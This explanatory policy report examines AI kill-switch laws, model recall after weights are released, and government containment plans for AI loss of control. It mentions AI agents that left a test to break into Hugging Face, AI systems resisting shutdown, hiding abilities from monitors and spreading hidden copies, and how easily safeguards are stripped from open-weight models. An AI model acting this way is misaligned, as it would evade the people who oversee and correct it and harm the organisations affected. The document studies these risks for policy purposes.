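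### The AI Kill Switch Act

A law can bind every developer at once, which no company can do. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, a bill to do this, on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would cover AI systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to be able to stop the system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut it down completely.

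The department would also have to consider requiring a graded set of "deployment corrections", the term O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023. These range from slowing the system down or disabling one of its capabilities to shutting it down, and include moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The bill does not require anyone to rehearse them.

The government could order a company to act only after a "covered incident" has occurred. The definition includes:

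- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The Homeland Security Secretary would first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the weights and notify users as far as practicable. It would have 48 hours to ask the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider, but the request would not suspend the order. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington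 to review the order within 60 days.

Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. Over the three months in the example, that comes to about $1.8 billion, far more than the $400 million the developer would save by selling. The maximum for other violations is $2 million a day, or about $180 million over the same period, too little to change the decision.

### What the bill would miss

The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The government could argue that the agents left the test when they attacked another company, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court might have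 to decide whether the exclusion applies. The bill would not cover a company that used a model only internally, because the company would not be offering that model to anyone.

The bill's sponsors are therefore too optimistic when they suggest that it addresses the problems this incident caused (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Removing the exclusion entirely would create a different problem, since developers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in tests to study it. A better rule would cover any test that affects systems outside the company.

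The bill might also not cover the weapons alarm described in the previous section. Nobody had died when the researcher reported it, and the model was helping with its user's goal. To apply the bill, the government would have to argue that the model had gone against its developer's instructions in a high-stakes setting, which counts as one form of losing control under the bill.

In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, though Democrats will then control the House and he will be their fourth-ranking member there.

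Governments already have some related powers. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine one that refuses. In the United States, Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a guide by the law firm WBD, says the shutdown cut off British users without warning. A country that relies on foreign models needs substitutes ready in case another government orders a shutdown.

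### Britain's data-centre proposal

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have added a power over the data centres where AI models run. The UK Parliament lists it as *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*.

| | US bill | British amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What the government could shut down | Large commercial AI systems | Data centres, or widely used AI systems that they run |
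| When it could act | After a covered incident | When it reasonably believes that AI has helped compromise a computer system and that this poses a catastrophic risk |
| Preparation | A working ability to shut down | Shutdown equipment, secure communications and regular emergency exercises |
| Report to legislators | Yes, with no deadline | Within seven days |
| Restarting | No set procedure | An incident report and measures to prevent a recurrence |

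The British version is closer to a bank's plan because it requires drills and sets conditions for restarting. Eleven MPs supported it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Members of the House of Lords later called for a similar power (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

The government opposed the idea in September. It argued that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar objection. They are right that Britain can't stop an American developer this way, but the power could protect a British hospital or power company from a faulty model running in a British data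 centre.

The government preferred other powers. Its clauses in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* would let ministers order providers of essential services to stop using a supplier's product that threatens national security. In October the government proposed broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on November 24, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

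### Could a government misuse the power?

A government could threaten to shut down a model because it disliked the developer's politics. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* mentions that a federal judge already found likely unlawful retaliation against protected speech in a dispute over AI. The US bill's safeguards against this are fairly weak, because the company would have to obey while it appealed and could lose many of its customers before a court ruled. An order that expired after a week unless a judge extended it would still allow a fast response but be much harder to abuse. Compensation for wrongful orders would also help, and the British amendment would let the High Court award it in some cases.

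A shutdown order may also be hard to carry out. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that advanced AI systems run across many computers, so no single button can turn them off. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, warns that an order in one country might reach only part of a system, or disable services unrelated to the incident. These difficulties are a good reason to require the inventories and drills described in the previous section. They are a weaker argument against the power to order a shutdown, since an unprepared developer would have the same trouble carrying out its own decision.

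Officials may also hesitate to use the power, especially against a model that millions of people rely on. The graded measures should reduce this hesitation, because slowing a model for a day is a much easier decision than shutting it down.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has shown that a developer will sometimes slow down without being ordered to. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay was meant to give the company time to improve security and alignment, and smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

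The delay probably postponed dangerous capabilities by very little. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated a median of two to three days, or at most half a day for each week of delay. The underlying problem, as Rosenbacke and colleagues describe it, is that each company can slow its own work but not the others'.

The estimate is a reason to doubt that one company's pause can do much for the world, but six weeks may still be enough for Anthropic to fix faults in its own security. The delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic would carry out a recovery plan, which would require it to stop at a time it had not chosen. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so the company could choose a convenient time and length.

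### Should a developer be ready to close?

Some people who worry about human extinction want a frontier developer to go further and shut itself down. They argue that if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars gave up its business because it couldn't make its product safe, governments would find the danger much harder to dismiss. A shutdown would also weaken the excuse that nobody can stop because everyone else will continue. A less drastic option is for the company to stop training more powerful models but keep selling the ones it has.

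The main objection is that the company's customers, staff and weights would go to others. A less careful rival could hire its researchers and advertise a safer product. OpenAI's experience in 2023 makes the loss of staff especially plausible. The government might demand the weights for national security, and the public might decide that the company was losing the race and wanted to quit without embarrassment.

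These objections are strong against one company closing suddenly, but much weaker against preparing to close. A developer could write down what evidence would make it close and ask outside evaluators to check for that evidence. The independent trust described in the previous section could hold the weights, although a government might still be able to seize them.

Keeping the staff from joining rivals would be harder. Paying 500 researchers $2 million a year each to work on safety for two years would cost $2 billion, and some would leave anyway. The developer would have to set that money aside while it was still in business, because few lenders would finance a company that had announced it was closing.

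## Can a model be recalled once its weights are out?

A developer can't recall a model once outsiders have a copy of its weights. It can't reach a copy on a private computer, or make the holder delete it or stop using it. It can still warn people, ask websites to remove copies and help potential victims defend themselves.

### What happens to each correction

O'Brien and colleagues limited their 2023 framework to models that people use through the developer's servers. They considered deployment corrections largely unenforceable for models that anyone can download.

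| Correction | What it does once outsiders hold the weights |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Nothing, because someone with a copy needs no account |
| Limit access | Nothing, because the speed depends on the holder's own computers |
| Restrict capabilities | Filters on the developer's servers no longer apply. Refusals trained into the weights remain until someone removes them |
| Restrict uses | A licence can forbid a use, but only people who obey it will stop |
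| Shut down | Turns off the developer's own service and leaves every other copy running |

Corrections that depend on the developer's servers do not work on copies of the model run elsewhere, but they still work on the developer's own service. If one criminal group steals the weights and keeps them to itself, the developer's filters still stop everyone else from misusing the model.

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in the newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* that a model with public weights can't have a kill switch. He reads the proposed AI Kill Switch Act as excluding such models because it applies only to models that a company hosts.

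### Release, theft and leaks

Weights can get out in three ways. A developer may publish them deliberately, which makes the model "open-weight". Someone may steal them, or a person who received them with permission may pass them on.

| | Deliberate release | Theft | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a copy | Anyone who wants one | Perhaps a single group | A few people at first, then possibly anyone |
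| Licence | Can bind companies that obey the law | The thief has none | Binds the original recipients, who may be hard to identify |
| Takedown requests | Weak if the licence allows copying | Useful if the thief publishes the weights | Most useful in the first hours |
| Warnings | To users and likely targets | To the police, the government and likely targets | To all of these |
| Defensive tools | Early access for people who repair software | The same | The same |

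Licences work best on companies with a reputation to protect. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot required very large commercial users of its K2 model to display the name "Kimi K2" in their products. A big company will probably comply with such a term, but criminals will ignore a licence that bans hacking.

Leaks are the easiest of the three to prevent. Meta let researchers download the weights of its first Llama model, and the weights soon spread to other people. A developer can avoid this by having researchers study the weights on its own computers.

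### How fast weights spread

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 open models from Hugging Face. These are its figures for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Time since release | Total downloads |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 429,000 |
| 30 days | 2.7 million |
| 90 days | 10.3 million |
| 180 days | 21.5 million |

This model's first-week downloads were about 19 times the benchmark that Lambert and Brand use for successful models of its size. Even that benchmark is roughly 22,000 downloads in a week.

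A more recent example is GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that is unusually good at hacking. Z.ai published the weights in late August 2026. The model's Hugging Face page has shown 410,074 downloads in one month. The page also listed 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones, which a recall would have had to cover too.

The number of downloads can differ from the number of copies or users, because automated software tests may download the same model many times, while a company may download it once and serve thousands of people. But a recall fails if even a few copies survive. Even if only one in 1,000 of the first week's downloads of gpt-oss-120b left a lasting copy, 429 copies would remain.

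A model's size slows its spread a little. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, which takes about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second. Few people own computers that can run such a model, so most would have to rent them from cloud companies. Those companies could refuse to run the model for suspicious customers, but they would first have to recognise the model.

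### Do built-in safeguards last?

So far, the safeguards in open-weight models don't last against someone determined to remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Many users lack the skill or any reason to try, but one skilled group can publish an altered version for everyone else.

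Tests of recent models support this. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered the institute's tests of two Chinese models. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI has no product to sell.

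Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) reviews fifteen of these safeguards and argues that they erode as retraining continues. The attacker alone decides how long to retrain, so a developer that tests a safeguard only against a short attack may badly overestimate its strength.

Removing dangerous material from the training data is more promising. *Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that this makes safeguards harder to tamper with. A model that never learned about dangerous pathogens has no hidden knowledge for retraining to bring back, although someone could still teach it about them.

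Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better for some dangers than others. A developer can leave out papers on pathogens without making its model a worse programmer. Hacking ability is harder to leave out, because finding a security flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Z.ai says GLM-5.3's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company increased the model's training.

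### How far open models trail closed ones

As of late 2026, the best open models are roughly three to seven months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap in general ability by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. Barry made a similar comparison for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

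| Open model | Ability | Time behind the best closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days on December 3 | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days on December 3 | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months in mid-2026 | AISI |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, roughly agrees with AISI's newer figure. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as similar to that of a closed model released four months earlier.

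Models with similar general ability can differ greatly in a specific dangerous ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that American and British government testers gave Kimi K3 41 hacking tasks in July. It achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of them, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should therefore compare it with other models on the dangerous ability in question.

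### What waiting is worth

Two economics papers from 1974 explain why an irreversible decision deserves extra caution. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considers whether to develop a natural area, and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* treats irreversible choices more generally. If people expect to learn more later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Comparing average outcomes as if nobody would learn anything leaves that value out.

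Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights now or in six months. Publishing now would bring the public $2 billion in benefits, and waiting would reduce this to $1.8 billion. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it would do $10 billion of harm. If it is dangerous, six months of testing has a 60% chance of revealing this, and the developer would then keep the weights private.

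Testing therefore has a 6% chance of stopping the release. There is a 4% chance that the model is dangerous and the developer publishes it anyway.

| | Publish now | Test for six months, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | $2 billion | 94% × $1.8 billion = $1.692 billion |
| Expected harm | 10% × $10 billion = $1 billion | 4% × $10 billion = $0.4 billion |
| Expected result | $1 billion | $1.292 billion |

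Publishing now looks worthwhile at $1 billion, but waiting is worth $292 million more. The gain comes entirely from the chance that the tests will change the decision. With these figures, waiting is better only if the tests have at least a 24% chance of revealing a real danger. If the developer waited without testing, the public would lose $200 million.

### If a rival publishes anyway

Now suppose a rival will publish an equally capable model today, with the same benefits and possible danger. The developer can no longer prevent the harm by waiting. Its own release would add only a little value, say $100 million from lower prices and more choice. Waiting six months would lose $10 million of that, whereas it would gain $292 million if the rival did not publish.

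But waiting is still the better choice unless the chance that the rival will publish is above about 97%. The rival may also be justifying its own release by pointing to the developer, in which case both could publish a model that neither would have published alone.

If the rival is four months behind, waiting to release a model may not prevent the harm, but it gives defenders four months to prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similarly capable models became available to attackers. This figure overstates how much safer the software became, because finding a flaw doesn't repair it, but the head start was clearly useful.

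Lawfare argues that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should put more effort into securing computer systems. This is a strong argument for better defences but a weaker one for publishing weights early, because those defences take time to build. Delaying publication by a few months would help much less against a new pathogen than against cyberattacks, because nobody can fix a pathogen with a software update.

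### The case for publishing weights

Outside researchers can study an open model without asking the developer's permission, and AISI says some of its own safety research requires access to weights. Mowshowitz relays a proposal to give researchers this access without publishing the weights. The developer could then still recall the model, but it could also deny access to its critics, so someone else should choose at least some of the researchers.

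Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack. The Stack reports that government restrictions had kept the company from using Anthropic's newest models. Nobody could withdraw its copy of GLM-5.2, so irreversibility was an advantage here. A hospital could likewise keep an open model as a backup in case a developer has to shut down the closed model it uses.

The argument about power is similar. If a few companies control every capable model, they can raise prices, change the models or cut off a country. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose crop diseases on a phone without a signal. These benefits are real, although Mozilla campaigns for open technology. But they come from small or specialised models,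 so they are weak evidence on whether a developer should publish the weights of a frontier model.

In July 2026 Nvidia and many other companies signed an open letter in favour of open weights. OpenAI and Google signed it later. According to Mowshowitz, Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban and wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that open weights necessarily help defenders more than attackers.

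Amodei is right about "necessarily". In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack the Firefox browser from published fixes, so attackers could exploit flaws that defenders had already repaired before the repairs reached users.

Supporters of open weights also argue that a model should be judged by how much risk it adds to that from models already available. This is a good argument for publishing a model that is well behind existing open ones, since keeping it private would protect almost nobody. It is much weaker for a model that would be more capable than any of them. Small increases in risk can also compound. If ten releases in a row each raised the risk by 10%, it would end up about 2.6 times as high as before the first.

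### Publishing in stages

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can keep the ability to recall the model for as long as possible by releasing it in stages. The conditions in this table are invented.

| Stage | Can the developer withdraw the model? | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Selected testers use it on the developer's servers | Yes, within minutes | Testers have no serious finding left to resolve |
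| The public uses it on the developer's servers | Yes, though customers need a substitute | Six months without a severe incident |
| Outside researchers study the weights on the developer's computers | Yes, unless the weights leak | The model can't give severe help even without its safeguards |
| Anyone can download the weights | No | None, because this is the last stage |

The third condition follows the logic of a living will because it assumes the safeguards have failed. A developer that tests a model only with its safeguards on learns little about the version attackers will use.

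Staging also reduces the benefits lost by waiting. In the earlier example, waiting six months cost the public $200 million in benefits. If people could use the model on the developer's servers in the meantime, and this preserved half of those benefits without causing harm, the expected result would rise from $1.292 billion to $1.392 billion.

Z.ai used a short version of this approach for GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety work and gave selected security partners access first. Ament and colleagues published their Firefox findings about two months after the weights came out. A longer trial might have revealed the problem while Z.ai could still act on it, although its partners may have known about it and judged the risk acceptable.

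The two-week delay was probably too short, and announcing its length in advance made it less useful. If a tester had found a serious problem on the thirteenth day, Z.ai could have kept the weights private only by breaking its public promise to release them. A developer can avoid this by announcing the conditions for release instead of a date.

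## What can be planned for harm that cannot be undone?

A plan can stop such harm from spreading, restore some services and support the victims, but it can't give back what they lost. A bank's plan can do more because the money a bank loses can be replaced.

### Why a bank can recover

A bank can recover from a large loss if the loss is money, someone else has the money to replace it, and most of the harm comes from disorder that a plan can reduce.

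The hypothetical bank that became insolvent by selling sound loans in a hurry shows how much harm disorder can do. If it had instead borrowed $40 billion from a central bank against those loans, it could have paid its depositors and kept all $8 billion of its capital.

An AI accident may meet some of these conditions and not others.

| Harm | Can anything replace the loss? | Is there a supply elsewhere? | How much of the harm comes from disorder? |
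|---|---|---|---|
| Bank failure | Yes, money | Usually, from bondholders, other banks or the central bank | Most of it |
| Deaths | No | No | None of the deaths that have already happened, but a poor response can cause more |
| Engineered epidemic | Not for the people who die | Medicine and staff, unless every country needs them at once | Potentially a lot, because early isolation and treatment save lives |
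| Exposed secrets | Yes for a password, no for a medical record or a weapon design | New passwords are easy to make | Some, because thieves can use a password until someone changes it |
| AI system outside anyone's control | Depends on what it has damaged | Only if some computers and services remain out of its reach | Depends on whether people can still stop it |

A country can borrow doctors from its neighbours during an epidemic, but not if they are all short of doctors. Bank recovery plans can fail for the same reason when the whole banking system is under stress. The exposure of a secret is harder to remedy if the secret can't be replaced. OpenAI could replace the passwords its agents read in July 2026, but a hospital can't give a patient a new medical history.

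Bank crises also do permanent damage. Someone who spends two years unemployed doesn't get those years back when the bank's capital recovers, and some families never regain the home or business they lost. Bank failures and AI catastrophes therefore differ partly in degree. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who study loss of control over AI at Apollo Research, cite evidence that longer bank crises have larger effects on the economy. A good bank plan shortens the crisis, and a good AI plan could too.

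Stopping harm does not repair it. Stix and colleagues compare stopping harm to interrupting a line of falling dominoes without standing the fallen ones back up. A bank resolution can stop some harm and repair some, because it can end a run and rebuild the bank's capital. Withdrawing an AI model only stops further harm, and it may not do even that once outsiders have the model's weights.

### When regaining control is costly, and when it is impossible

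*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases where people could regain control of an AI system by accepting extreme losses from cases where they could not regain it at all.

If regaining control of an AI system is extremely difficult, governments need a response plan. They would first contain the system by cutting off what it depends on, such as data centres, networks or electricity. They would then have to remove the threat before reconnecting anything, because a system that had hidden copies of itself on people's devices could start again as soon as the networks came back.

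The right kind of containment depends on whether the system is working against people. If several AI systems have accidentally fallen into a harmful loop, an automatic circuit breaker can disconnect them, much as a stock exchange halts trading. If a system is deliberately resisting control, officials would take increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they had confirmed that the threat was gone. Gruetzemacher divides the measures into three classes.

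| Class | What people would restrict or shut down | Damage from the shutdown itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Limited |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, networks or robots | Severe, because supply chains depend on them |
| 2 | Power and production over a wide area | Catastrophic, possibly affecting billions of people |

OpenAI needed only Class 0 measures in July 2026, because it could stop its agents on computers it controlled.

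Gruetzemacher suggests officials move to a higher class when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the shutdown would do. For a danger that is still growing, they should use the damage they expect, because damage already done is a late indicator, like a bank's quarterly accounts.

If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless, so all the work has to happen beforehand. The aim is to make regaining control possible, even if it requires extreme sacrifices, by building barriers that work without anyone having to outsmart the AI system. For example, robots could have hardware that stops them working unless they regularly receive a coded permission from equipment that people control. Power stations could have a physical shutdown that no hacker could bypass.

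Gruetzemacher also wants governments to make shutdowns less harmful by securing supplies of food, medicine and power. This may be the most useful lesson, because in the Credit Suisse case Swiss officials had a plan but feared it would damage the economy. Leaders would be even more reluctant to turn off a country's networks if they expected people to go hungry.

The framework's main weakness is that it leaves out detection. During an incident, officials may not know whether a system is resisting them or whether they can still regain control. This uncertainty is a reason to try the less disruptive forms of containment early, since giving up too soon would be a terrible mistake.

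### Three degrees of losing control

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts loss of control by how much harm it does and how hard that harm is to stop. "Deviation" covers events below the threshold for a national emergency, which Stix and colleagues set at about $1.4 billion in economic damage. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction.

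| Apollo Research's degree | Closest case in Gruetzemacher's framework | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Mostly too small for the framework | The developer's own recovery plan |
| Bounded | Extremely costly to regain control | Containment and recovery, led by governments |
| Strict | Impossible to regain control | Prevention, and barriers built in advance |

The last row is only a rough match. Gruetzemacher's impossible cases include futures in which people survive but never regain control. Stix and colleagues left out the gradual loss of human power because it was too uncertain for their method.

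Their method also handles small but permanent harm poorly. They reviewed 130 works and found 12 scenarios concrete enough to graph by severity and persistence. But they used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes, so the graph can't separate a brief disaster from a lasting one. An accident that killed one person would count as a deviation, although nothing could undo it. A plan therefore has to consider whether a harm is reversible as well as how large it is.

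Apollo Research also warns of a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough ability and access that a single malfunction could cause a bounded or strict loss of control. It recommends avoiding or delaying that state by limiting where companies use powerful systems and what those systems may do. If society reaches it anyway, Apollo Research recommends strict monitoring and emergency plans that are easy to activate. This is sensible advice for cases where recovery is impossible, because limits on access can still prevent harm.

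### Should the next dollar go to prevention or recovery?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a formula for the chance of a permanent outcome, which can be human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future.

Chance of a permanent outcome through catastrophe = chance of catastrophe × chance of not recovering from it

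They add a separate term for permanent outcomes that happen without a catastrophe, such as people gradually handing so much authority to AI systems that they can never take it back.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe. A government can spend $1 billion on prevention, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 9%, or on recovery, which lowers the chance of not recovering by five percentage points. These figures are invented and leave out the separate term.

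| Chance of not recovering, before any spending | Permanent outcome with no spending | After spending on prevention | After spending on recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 9.0% | 8.1% | 8.5% |

Recovery is the better choice in the top row and prevention in the bottom row, because each reduces its own part of the formula by the larger proportion there. *Defense in depth* explains that halving either chance would halve the total, however large or small that chance was. Prevention always removes a tenth of the chance of catastrophe. Recovery removes five points, which is a quarter of 20% but only about an eighteenth of 90%. If recovery were impossible, spending on it would achieve nothing.

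The table understates the value of prevention because it counts only permanent outcomes. If a catastrophe would kill 10 million people even if society later recovered, lowering its chance by one percentage point would save 100,000 lives on average. Spending on recovery would save none of those lives unless it also made the catastrophe less deadly.

Prevention may also stop only catastrophes from which society would have recovered. Suppose the 10% chance of catastrophe consists of an 8% chance of one society would recover from and a 2% chance of one it would not. If prevention cuts the 8% to 7%, the chance of a permanent outcome stays at 2%. The chance of not recovering from a catastrophe, if one happens, rises from 20% to about 22%, although nothing has become more dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend looking at the whole formula instead of the chance of recovery alone.

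In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and rebuild. They conclude that investing substantially in all three is usually best. This is a good default when nobody knows the probabilities, especially if a layer has received little funding and could still be improved cheaply.

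### Is preparing for failure undervalued?

Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI developers spend too little on preparing for failure because they would pay for it while everyone else shared the benefit. For instance, a developer that helps hospitals prepare for a shutdown also protects them when a rival's model fails.

Even very good prevention will sometimes fail. If safeguards stop 99% of dangerous incidents and 100 such incidents occur independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. Mengesha still thinks prevention matters most for risks to human survival, but argues that extra effort may now do more good elsewhere.

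The best objection to preparation is that it can make people complacent. Mengesha acknowledges that companies might treat filing a plan as enough, or promise responses they can't carry out. In the example above, recovery spending lowers the chance that a catastrophe is permanent from 20% to 15%. If it also made developers careless enough to raise the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 14%, the overall chance of a permanent catastrophe would rise from 2% to 2.1%.

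This is a strong reason not to accept a recovery plan as grounds for releasing a riskier model. It is a weaker reason for having no plan, since a regulator can require one and keep its release standards unchanged. Banks had a similar problem before 2008, when the expectation of a rescue encouraged them to grow. The danger came mostly from who would pay for the rescue, and much less from preparing for one.

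Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans, in which developers, cloud companies, government agencies and operators of essential services would describe what they would do in the same set of scenarios. The plans would be checked for gaps and overlaps, a check that nobody had to make for European banks' recovery plans. Companies could also post bonds, much like the deposit with a trustee described earlier, and lose them if they failed to act when their own triggers were met.

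### What public bodies can prepare

A developer's plan mainly covers its own models and customers. Governments, hospitals and other public services would do most of the work of repairing wider damage.

| Preparation | What it could limit or restore | What it could not repair |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency teams and drills | Delay before people contain the system | Harm done before containment |
| A national emergency system | Rescue, shelter, medical care and damaged buildings | Deaths and exposed secrets |
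| Independent backups | Deleted records and interrupted services | Privacy, or harm during the interruption |
| Compensation | Lost income, property and medical bills | Lives, or losses larger than the fund |

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on its warning signs. It also recommends that developers practise escalating an alarm and prepare fast, flexible containment measures, and that governments consider mandatory incident reports, protect whistleblowers, and track large computing resources.

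These steps could save hours when time is short, but they wouldn't repair any harm. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if a system has gained control of many resources before anyone notices.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed a US government unit for AI emergencies, a hotline with trained staff, and regular drills. It also proposed separate plans for loss of control, stolen model weights and biological weapons. Separate plans make sense because turning off a data centre could stop an AI system but not a virus that was already spreading.

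Some existing institutions could take on part of this work. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. This would suit a market crash, but bank regulators could do little in an epidemic.

### China's emergency system

China's Emergency Response Law already covers the whole course of a disaster in four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for warning signs, rescue, and rebuilding. In February 2025, a new national plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas for monitoring and prevention. That September, a Chinese standards committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI services and sort incidents into four levels of severity.

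In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) propose that China require developers to test for dangerous abilities and decide in advance what safeguards each level of ability calls for. This would strengthen the first two phases. They compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes and say they are less interested in fire escapes.

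The proposal would therefore do little for recovery. The emergency system it builds on could do more, because officials already use it to organise rescue and rebuilding after natural disasters. A country with such a system wouldn't have to decide during an AI emergency who was in charge of shelter or medical supplies. But experience with earthquakes may not help much against an AI system that keeps causing damage while rescuers work.

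### Backups that fail separately

An independent backup is the closest equivalent to the money that rescues a bank, because it can fully replace some losses. A hospital that copies its records every night and keeps the copies offline would lose at most a day of entries if an AI agent deleted the originals. If the copies were on the same network, the agent might delete those too.

For services, the backup might be paper forms in a hospital or manual controls in a power station. Backups cannot restore secrecy, because the thief still has the stolen file.

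Few countries can be confident that their preparations would work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to make society more resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that resilience improves with repeated practice, but that there are few chances to practise. It recommends learning from today's smaller incidents, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, before more serious ones occur. A hospital can learn a lot about its backups from an ordinary cyberattack, but nobody can practise recovering from the permanent loss of human control.

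### Paying the victims

Compensation can replace a victim's income, pay for medical care, or support the family after a death. It works only if the money is available when people need it, and a developer that has just caused a catastrophe may be bankrupt.

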